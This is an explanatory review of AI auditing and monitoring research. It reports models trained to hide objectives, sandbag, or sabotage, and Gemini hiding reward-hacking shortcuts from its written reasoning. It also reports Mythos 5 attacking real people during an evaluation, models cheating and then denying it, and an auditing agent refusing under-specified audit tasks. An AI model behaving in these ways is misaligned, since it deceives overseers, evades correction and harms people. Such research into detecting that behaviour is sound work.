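Popowski and colleagues also tested whether people can predict only simple algorithms. They showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without telling them how it worked. Participants then guessed which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Their guesses were most accurate when the algorithm met three conditions: it used a concept they would readily think of, its behaviour formed a single idea, and it applied that idea much as they would. A large language model that ranked posts by a familiar idea could meet all three. A basic algorithm that counted certain words could fail one, and then people's guesses were close to random.

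Preferring predictable systems is probably healthier than admiring obscure ones, but a predictable system can still be inaccurate. A nurse might learn to predict a sepsis score very well because it rises with temperature, and still not know that it misses patients whose temperature stays normal. People who can predict a complex model's output in typical cases may also be unable to predict its rare errors.

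### Do credentials and fame track accuracy?

People would be right to rate famous experts' work more highly if those experts were much more accurate than others. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected some 28,000 predictions over many years from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts, journalists and others, on events such as elections, wars and changes in inflation. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's Cato Unbound essay *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same.

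Tetlock and Gardner write that forecasters gain little accuracy from knowing more than an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that doctorates, professorships and Nobel prizes add almost nothing. Accuracy did vary with style of thinking. The worse forecasters applied one big idea to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible, while the better ones drew on many sources and spoke in probabilities.

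More famous experts made less accurate forecasts, Colvin (2006) reported in *Ditch the 'Experts'* in Fortune magazine. A likely reason is that fame selects for confidence, which is a poor basis for trusting a forecast. According to Marquette University Law School, journalists and television bookers tended to call experts who made strong, coherent points. A forecaster who sees many sides of a question makes a duller guest. The New Atlantis quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

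The economist Bryan Caplan objects, in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, that Tetlock deliberately chose hard and controversial questions and left out any that experts would have found dumb. The results therefore show that experts are overconfident where they disagree, not that they are wrong about the core findings of their field. The study is also a limited test of credentials because nearly all the forecasters were already professionals, so it mostly compares experts with more and less impressive credentials. Even if a doctorate adds little within such a group, it could still distinguish its members from the general public.

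A developer's reputation also differs from a pundit's. Companies build their reputations partly on products that people can try, and researchers win prizes partly for results that others have checked. Tetlock's findings apply more closely when a well-known researcher predicts how a new model will behave in untested conditions, because that is a forecast on a contested question.

Other results suggest that a credential can be informative when it matches the task. In Eriksson's experiment, only the people with technical degrees were not impressed by the equation. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled the most experienced radiologists least often. A credential from another field gives much less assurance, as with the former statesmen on the board of Theranos, the blood-testing company. A hospital manager assessing a distinguished team should therefore ask whether anyone on it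 has worked on sepsis.

The evidence on sophistication is mixed too. Tetlock's experts were less accurate than the crude rule of predicting more of the same, but formal statistical models beat both. This result justified using the more complex methods because all the predictions had been scored in the same way.

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals researchers have studied. Cato Unbound attributes this to their habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after quick, clear feedback. AI developers could do the same by publishing, before each release, how many cases they expect the model to miss at a new hospital, and later how many it missed.

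## Audit experiments in which the right answer is known

An audit that reports no serious faults may mean that the model has none, or that the auditors missed them. It is usually hard to tell which, because nobody has a full list of the model's faults. Researchers can instead train a fault into a model and ask auditors who don't know about it to find it. Such models are called "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Researchers can vary what the auditors are able to see and count how often they find the fault. Some experiments also include models without a planted fault, because an auditor could avoid missing any faults by calling every model faulty.

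### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an "auditing game", described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers in place of human raters. Marks and colleagues taught a chatbot about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as scoring answers higher when they include film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the chatbot found the hidden objective.

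Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team that failed had only black-box access. Its failure is weak evidence that auditors need to see a model's weights, because no other team worked without them and this team also lacked the training data, which alone might have revealed the objective.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) suggests that both kinds of access helped. Anthropic set AI agents the same challenge and let them chat with the model, examine its internal activity and search its training data. Interpretability tools and the data search were both key to finding the model's objective. A single agent found it in 13% of runs, and often stuck to an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had developed the agents on this challenge, so they might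 do worse on an unfamiliar model.

In the original game, auditors with black-box access could still sometimes get the model to reveal something about its biases. Asking it to continue a passage describing the assistant's odd behaviour worked in 11.4% of attempts, and having it write the user's next message instead of its own worked in 1.2%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and found that neither method worked once they had trained it to conceal its objective.

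The researchers had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature became active whenever the model exploited a bias, such as by recommending a film or quoting a country's population for no reason, but it also responded to chemistry terms. The researchers already knew what the model was hiding, and they did not test whether an auditor without that knowledge would have understood what the feature indicated.

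### More hidden behaviours, and healthy decoys

AuditBench extends the game to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any guess was right.

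With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers. They raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but they lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training against confession. For the hardest group of models, no tool added more than 2.1 points.

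These results depend on the auditor's skill as well as its access. For example, one white-box tool highlighted features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the auditing agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent also never used a plain text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered one. A stronger agent might learn much more from the same access.

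AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The UK AI Security Institute's game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was harder in this respect because only two of its five models hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were decoys that hid no abilities but had odd habits that made them look suspicious.

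After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the models that hid its abilities and wrongly flagged all three healthy ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they got two right. Tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. One team and five models are too few to estimate how often auditors fail, but the result shows that specialists can misclassify most of the models they examine even after a long investigation.

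Further training was more useful for measuring the models' abilities than for identifying which ones had hidden them. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of both models. It also improved some healthy models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An overseer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to settle that question.

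### What access, data and computing power are worth

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much each of an auditor's resources contributes. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that produces a verdict from whatever the auditor can see of a model. They trained the probe on cases with known answers and scored it on new ones. They repeated this for many combinations of access (how far into the model the auditor could see), data (how many queries the auditor could make) and computing power (how many weights the probe had).

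At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the numerical values behind that answer, then the internal layer closest to the output, and so on towards the input. If two combinations of resources give the same score, an auditor could accept one in place of the other. For example, a company that refused to reveal its model's internal activity might agree to more queries instead.

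| Task | Models audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one internal layer |

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as the average sepsis risk it gives to men and to women. The largest possible gap is 1. With the larger probes, extra queries reduced the average error in estimating the gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while extra access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

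This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the auditor's main problem is sampling error, which looking inside the model does little to reduce. Suppose individual predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the auditor queries *n* cases, half from each group. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 0.6/√*n*, which is 0.30 for 4 queries and 0.06 for 100.

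In the manipulation task, an auditor sends in one patient's record, and a dishonest developer secretly runs a different record through the model and returns the result. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing a very similar record that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

The probe's AUROC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means perfect separation. When the probe had only the final prediction, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare yes or no contains no information about which record produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the numerical score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last internal layer 0.06 and the first internal layer 0.05.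 The first layer probably helps because it still holds details of the input that later layers discard.

Even with full access, these gains raise the average to only about 0.69. The developer in this experiment also handed over the real internal activity for the substituted record. A more determined cheat might fake that activity too, although faking several layers consistently is harder than changing one answer. An auditor who can run her own copy of the model avoids this problem, provided it is the version the developer's customers use.

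For the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four language models. The researchers used existing transcripts in which a model judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and judged the same statement correctly without that instruction. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

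| Transcripts available to the auditor | AUROC without internal layers | AUROC with one internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Giving the probe a single layer therefore helped slightly more than giving it thirty times as much data. Almost all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. The averages hide large differences between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model, so a rule about access based on tests of one model could be wrong for another.

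An auditor would also struggle to match these scores in practice. To train a probe, she needs transcripts already labelled as lies or honest replies, which may not exist for the behaviour she is worried about. The study's performance maps also show, for each combination of resources, the run that did best on the test cases out of 64, and a real auditor would not know which run that was.

### When the lies are of a new kind

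The probes did much worse on kinds of lie not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC was 0.99 for the familiar kind and 0.67 for new kinds. In one new kind, the model denied knowing an answer after the user revealed a harmful purpose. In another, it picked a different answer from its usual one. On the second, the probes for the Llama and Mistral models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

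The difference between an AUROC of 0.99 and one of 0.67 is large in practice. Suppose the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of honest replies. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 95% of the lies, while one with 0.67 would catch about 15%.

More resources sometimes made this worse. When the probes had access to internal layers, their performance on new lies held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, even as their score on the familiar kind kept rising. The average loss was small, at 0.015 to 0.028, and extra data helped in some cases. In the setting where the model picked a different answer, more access also hurt. Probes did best with a short summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, and somewhat worse once they had access to internal layers. Larger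 probes did modestly better on new lies, by 0.030.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learned features specific to the lies in their training data. These features may partly reflect the instruction to deceive, in which case the probes are detecting both the instruction and the lie. This would fit the results for Llama, where performance dropped least in a setting that can also include instructions to lie. A model that deceived users for some other reason might not show the features that reflect the instruction.

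This is a serious problem for an overseer who reads that a lie detector scored 0.99. The score could be accurate for the lies the auditor collected, and adding more of the same kind would make the detector look even better. To learn how the detector handles unfamiliar lies, the auditor has to leave some kinds out of the training data and test on those, as this study did. Even then, the model's real lies may differ from every kind the auditor collected.

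### The debate over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading AI systems had mostly been given little more than that. Companies had also lobbied to keep access limited. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

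They argued that a system has too many possible inputs for auditors to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. With black-box access, auditors also cannot study the model separately from its filters. A developer who knows the tests can change the outputs on them without correcting the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defended black-box access as a minimum, partly because auditors can easily query an AI system many times and use the same tests on any type of model. Sarah Cen co-wrote both that paper and the new study of auditors' resources, which supports each side on different tasks. Its fairness results show that an auditor may gain little from seeing inside a model if her question is about the model's average outputs. Its manipulation results support Casper and colleagues. They also qualify the earlier paper's claim that black-box results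 reflect how a system behaves in practice, which holds only if the answers really came from the auditor's inputs.

The lie-detection results suggest a compromise in which a company reveals one internal layer, the source of most of the benefit, without giving auditors the weights. Casper and colleagues call such partial access "grey-box". However, the compromise was tested only on probes trained with labelled examples, and it did not solve the problem of unfamiliar lies.

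The new study did not test access to documents, code or training data, which Casper and colleagues also considered important. The auditing game gives their view some support, since searching the training data was important to winning. An overseer negotiating an audit should therefore start with the question she wants answered. If a hospital wants to know whether a sepsis model misses more cases in women than in men, it should ask for data on more patients with known outcomes before it asks for the model's weights.

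### Letting an AI do the audit

AI agents can run many more tests than human auditors can. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could audit small neural networks that predict death within a month of a bleed around the brain. They trained the networks on simulated patients, so they knew every true relationship in the data. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that began to rise when a laboratory value passed 6, and others contained none.

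When Astra had to read the weights without any tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but in four of six runs on networks with 3,457. When it could run calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. In 12 of the 39 successful runs, Astra had black-box access.

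Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. Because of the error, the network predicted odds of death for these women that were about a fifth of the correct figure. With the calculation tool, Astra identified the group in all six runs, three of them with black-box access. It raised one false alarm in six runs on a network without the error.

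How often Astra declined a task depended heavily on how the researchers phrased their instructions. With a one-line instruction and no tools, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, often because the request left something undefined, such as what a group's predicted risk should be compared with to judge whether it was distorted. After Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose a sensible assumption, state it and continue, it declined none of 24. An overseer should count a refusal as an unfinished audit, not as a clean result.

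A simple script found the same group in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang designed the script's search knowing what form the error took, whereas Astra designed its own search. This suggests that an AI auditor is most useful when nobody has specified what to look for, and that a hospital with a specific worry may be better off with ordinary statistics.

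Astra's audit compared each group's predicted risk with the risk implied by the group's other characteristics. It could show that the network treated women farmers differently, but not that the network was wrong to do so. If these women really did survive more often, the audit would have reported the same difference for an accurate network. An auditor would need to know what happened to the patients to tell whether the network was wrong.

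Some of Astra's other findings were noise. When it had the calculation tool, it listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run even for networks with no planted relationship. These were small but real irregularities in the networks, and Astra reported their sizes correctly, but a hurried reader could mistake them for medical discoveries. Training several networks on resamples of the same patients did not filter them out, because the networks shared some of the irregularities.

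Astra was also worse at repairing a network than at auditing it. When Liu and Yang asked it to raise one group's log-odds of death by exactly 1.6 and leave everyone else's unchanged, it raised every patient's by 0.8. This minimized the largest error for any patient, but it was not what they wanted. A hospital that lets an AI auditor fix the problems it finds would need to audit the repaired model.

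Someone also has to check the AI auditor's conclusions, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and added two harmless versions. An AI auditor then held about 2,100 test conversations. It almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs because thousands of milder oddities obscured the evidence.

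A human researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. This is encouraging, but the researcher had experience auditing Anthropic's models, and nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide their sabotage. A hospital that receives only an AI auditor's summary would have no such expert and no conversations to read.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

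All these results depend on how closely planted faults resemble accidental ones. Researchers usually plant a fault by briefly training the model on one narrow subject, which may leave unusually clear traces inside it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed each quirk about equally often.

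The versions still differed greatly in how easily interpretability tools could expose the quirk. One tool, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity, was right 41.1% of the time on models the researchers had trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time on models that had learned the quirk by imitating those models' answers. Quirks were also often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the original training data, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. The tools generally did best when they could compare the altered model with a version that lacked the quirk, but an auditor of a real model may have no such version.

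*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

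The researchers collected thousands of such cases and asked an AI agent to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier auditing games did not improve its predictions compared with reading the conversation alone. Their output often included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from discovering a hidden objective, so the tools could still be useful for audits. But success on planted faults is not enough to show that they will work on natural ones.

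Planting a fault can also damage a model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that an altered model should keep the original's general abilities, because otherwise researchers learn little from it about how capable models behave. According to its review of earlier work, the 2025 auditing game reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but not whether the model could still chat normally.

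The bias can also make auditing look too hard. Taylor and colleagues point out that deliberately trained deception may be harder to catch than accidental deception, because a model that has to work out for itself how to deceive might reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

The size of the models also limits what these experiments can show. Szablewski and colleagues used models with about a billion weights, and the clinical networks had fewer than 40,000. The clinical networks were easy to explore from outside because they had only 20 inputs and their predictions were smooth, which probably helps explain why black-box access was enough. A language model can be given a vastly larger range of prompts, and a fault might appear in response to only a few of them.

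## Measurements of what current models reveal to their overseers

Overseers of a model in ordinary use have no list of its faults to check their findings against. They can watch how the model behaves in tests, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or use tools that examine its internal activity. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

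### Test recognition

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases.

This does not show that the model behaved differently as a result. It may have considered the possibility and dismissed it, or decided that it was in a test and done what it would have done anyway. How often the same thought comes up in real use also matters. If the model considered the possibility in 95% of ordinary conversations too, the tests could still be a fair sample of its behaviour, but if it did so in only 5%, the tests would mostly show the model in a state that its users rarely see.

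An overseer could look only at the 4% of cases without the suspicion, but 1,000 test runs would include only about 40 of them. If the model behaved well in all 40, the rule of three would put its rate of bad behaviour below about 7.5%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 clean runs. Those 40 runs might also be unusual in other ways, for example because the tasks were too dull to look like tests.

Anthropic has published a measure that comes closer to capturing how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's internal activity connects test recognition to a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared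 with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. This is a reasonable complaint. To find out, a developer could give a model the same tasks with and without signs of a test and compare how often it misbehaves.

The effect could be in either direction. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside its task during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

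Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model recognises the test, because the model might behave worse if it didn't.

### Models that recognise the user

A model can also detect who is using it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, includes the user's account email address in the text sent to the model. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in a study for the research group Transluce, tested whether this affects the model's answers to questions unrelated to the user.

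The study used 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. Models did four tasks with each identity, with 100 items per setup. They had to say how they would act in a dilemma and how confident they were that they would do so, estimate their chance of solving hard problems, grade an answer, and respond to requests that might or might not be harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the rest.

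| Measure | Average for well-known AI figures, compared with ordinary users |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as stated | 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | 1.5 percentage points lower |
| Grade given to an answer, out of 10 | 0.11 lower |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence in the dilemma task | 4.0 percentage points higher |
| Outright refusals of borderline requests | About the same |

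These average differences are too consistent to be due to chance, but they are small. A drop of 0.11 in a grade would rarely change an auditor's conclusion. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the effect seems to come partly from the employer and partly from the name.

Some individuals had a much larger effect. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. The most extreme of 280 results is usually due in part to chance, but Askell's drop in confidence was nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users.

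The team also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence for 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. When the team repeated the full experiment on another model, GLM-5.2, the name of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest overall shift and Askell's ranked 45th. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a list of influential names for one model applies to another.

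Some of these differences may be harmless or even sensible, since a safety researcher is more likely than most people to have a good reason for asking how hoaxes work. The tasks also mostly measured what the model wrote about itself, not what it did over a long piece of work. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful, but they worry that safety tests, which tend to use invented people and companies, could miss behaviour that depends on a real identity. Tests could also miss how the model treats ordinary users if a well-known auditor runs them all from her own account. She could repeat some from an ordinary nurse's account and compare the results.

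### What written reasoning leaves out

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the model solves harder problems by writing down intermediate results, which become part of its input for the next step. If a task is too hard for one step, some of the work has to pass through this text, known as the chain of thought, which an overseer can read.

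Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is also much better at this than earlier Claude models. These models may therefore do a good deal of reasoning that overseers can't see, even when they write nothing down.

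Training can also change what a model writes without improving what it does. Developers try to discourage "reward hacking", in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less.

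The model mentioned them less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the accompanying safety report, gives the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them as 11.2% at the start of training and 36.4% at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 at the start the figures would be:

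| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

An overseer who tracked only the model's words would have thought the problem was shrinking, even though unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, but the run was small and not part of any product, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

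A mention of a shortcut in the reasoning is still a good reason to investigate, and even at the end of the run the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts it took. But the absence of a mention became weaker evidence that the model had not used one. If 10% of answers used a shortcut at the start and 12.6% at the end, and the model never mentioned a shortcut it had not taken, the share of answers that used a shortcut among those that mentioned none would rise from 1.2% to 5.0%. To detect this change, an overseer needs an independent check of the answers, because reading more transcripts will not reveal it. She should also ask the developer whether any part of training scored the reasoning. Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

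A model's reasoning can also omit an influence when nobody trained the model to omit it. In the main Transluce experiment, a judge model found an explicit mention of the user's identity in only 0.84% of 14,066 trials. Researchers saw only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, which may have dropped some mentions. But the model's confidence about its own behaviour also shifted when it did not reason, so the influence evidently does not have to pass through the written reasoning.

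Mentions of the user's identity in models' reasoning have become rarer in most model families. In the comparison across 24 models, GLM-4.6 mentioned it in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. The behavioural shifts did not shrink correspondingly, so a low rate of mentions is weak evidence that the user's identity has no effect.

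AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The finding covers only models given explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often models do this in real use. An overseer may not know that a model has this ability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its written reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew when it came out because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

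Overseers cannot rely on asking a model afterwards what it did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and most would not admit it when asked. Models' written reasoning has a better record. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own activity, their reasoning still revealed it. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to conceal or requires a lot of reasoning.

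### Turning internal activity into text

A model's internal activity may contain traces of things its reasoning omits. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a way to translate these numbers into sentences.

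The method uses two extra models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Researchers run the original model on some text and copy its activations, *h*, at a single point. The first extra model, the verbaliser *V*, receives *h* and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor *R*, receives only that description and outputs an estimate of *h*. Training adjusts both to make *R*(*V*(*h*)) as close as possible to *h*. A description that leaves out something important should give a worse reconstruction, so training favours more informative descriptions.

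In an invented example, a hospital's model summarises a patient's record, and the verbaliser writes that the record "looks like a constructed test of whether the summary will mention a dosing error". This gives the overseer a definite claim about what the model's activations represent, even if there is no mention of a test in the model's own reasoning.

A good reconstruction is not enough reason to accept the claim, because nothing in training explicitly rewards descriptions for being true or for making sense to people. The verbaliser could add a false detail that the reconstructor ignores, or the two could come to use a phrase in a sense that no reader would guess.

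Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions in other ways. They checked whether the descriptions contained facts the model could infer from a conversation, such as the user's occupation, and found that the descriptions grew more informative during training in three Claude models. They also checked particular claims with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompt. In the hospital example, an overseer could replace the artificial-looking parts of the record with realistic ones. If the description stopped mentioning a test and the summary also changed, she would have much better evidence that recognizing a test had affected the summary.

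In another trial, AI agents used the tool to audit a deliberately misaligned model. They did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data, which had been very important in the original auditing game. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method also found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Counting mentions of testing in the model's written reasoning would have missed these cases. Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 avoids that problem because it is based on interpretability tools, but any errors in the tools' results would also affect the figure.

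Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, give less detail. The lens reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages many of these tables into one fixed rule per layer for converting activations into likely words. Some positions in a text give very noisy tables, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activations and largely discarded the groups that gave poor results. Their version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they describe the work as preliminary.

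A probe checks a model's internal activity for only one thing. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it quickly enough to monitor a model while it works. The lie-detecting probes in the audit experiments did much worse on unfamiliar lies, so a buyer should ask how well Goodfire's probes detect kinds of reward hacking that were not in their training data.

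### Why a complete explanation is still missing

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team shifted partly because of urgency, as models' written reasoning is becoming less informative and investigators need to know why models have misbehaved. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has also proved difficult, whereas translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be practical. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations on models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

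Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains some of the difficulty. Researchers hoped to read a network's weights like a program, with each weight describing how one part affects another in every context. This is hard because one neuron can contribute to several concepts. On the standard view, this happens because networks use "superposition", representing more concepts than they have separate dimensions for.

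Suppose a network has to represent three concepts with two numbers. It can assign each concept an arrow of length 1 on a flat page, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. To measure how strongly a concept is present, the network multiplies each of its two current numbers by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow and adds the results. If only the first concept is present, its reading is 1, but the readings for the other two are −0.5 instead of 0. These false readings do little harm if the concepts rarely matter at the same time, but a person reading the weights would see connections between unrelated concepts.

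Turner and colleagues argue that this problem would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of the network's concepts, because the concepts have to share limited space as they pass between layers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between concepts went unused across millions of words and word fragments because the two connected concepts were never active together. Researchers can look for the connections that matter by watching the model process a lot of text. But a connection that plays no part in that text could still matter for an input nobody has tried, so the explanation has the same sampling problem as an ordinary test.

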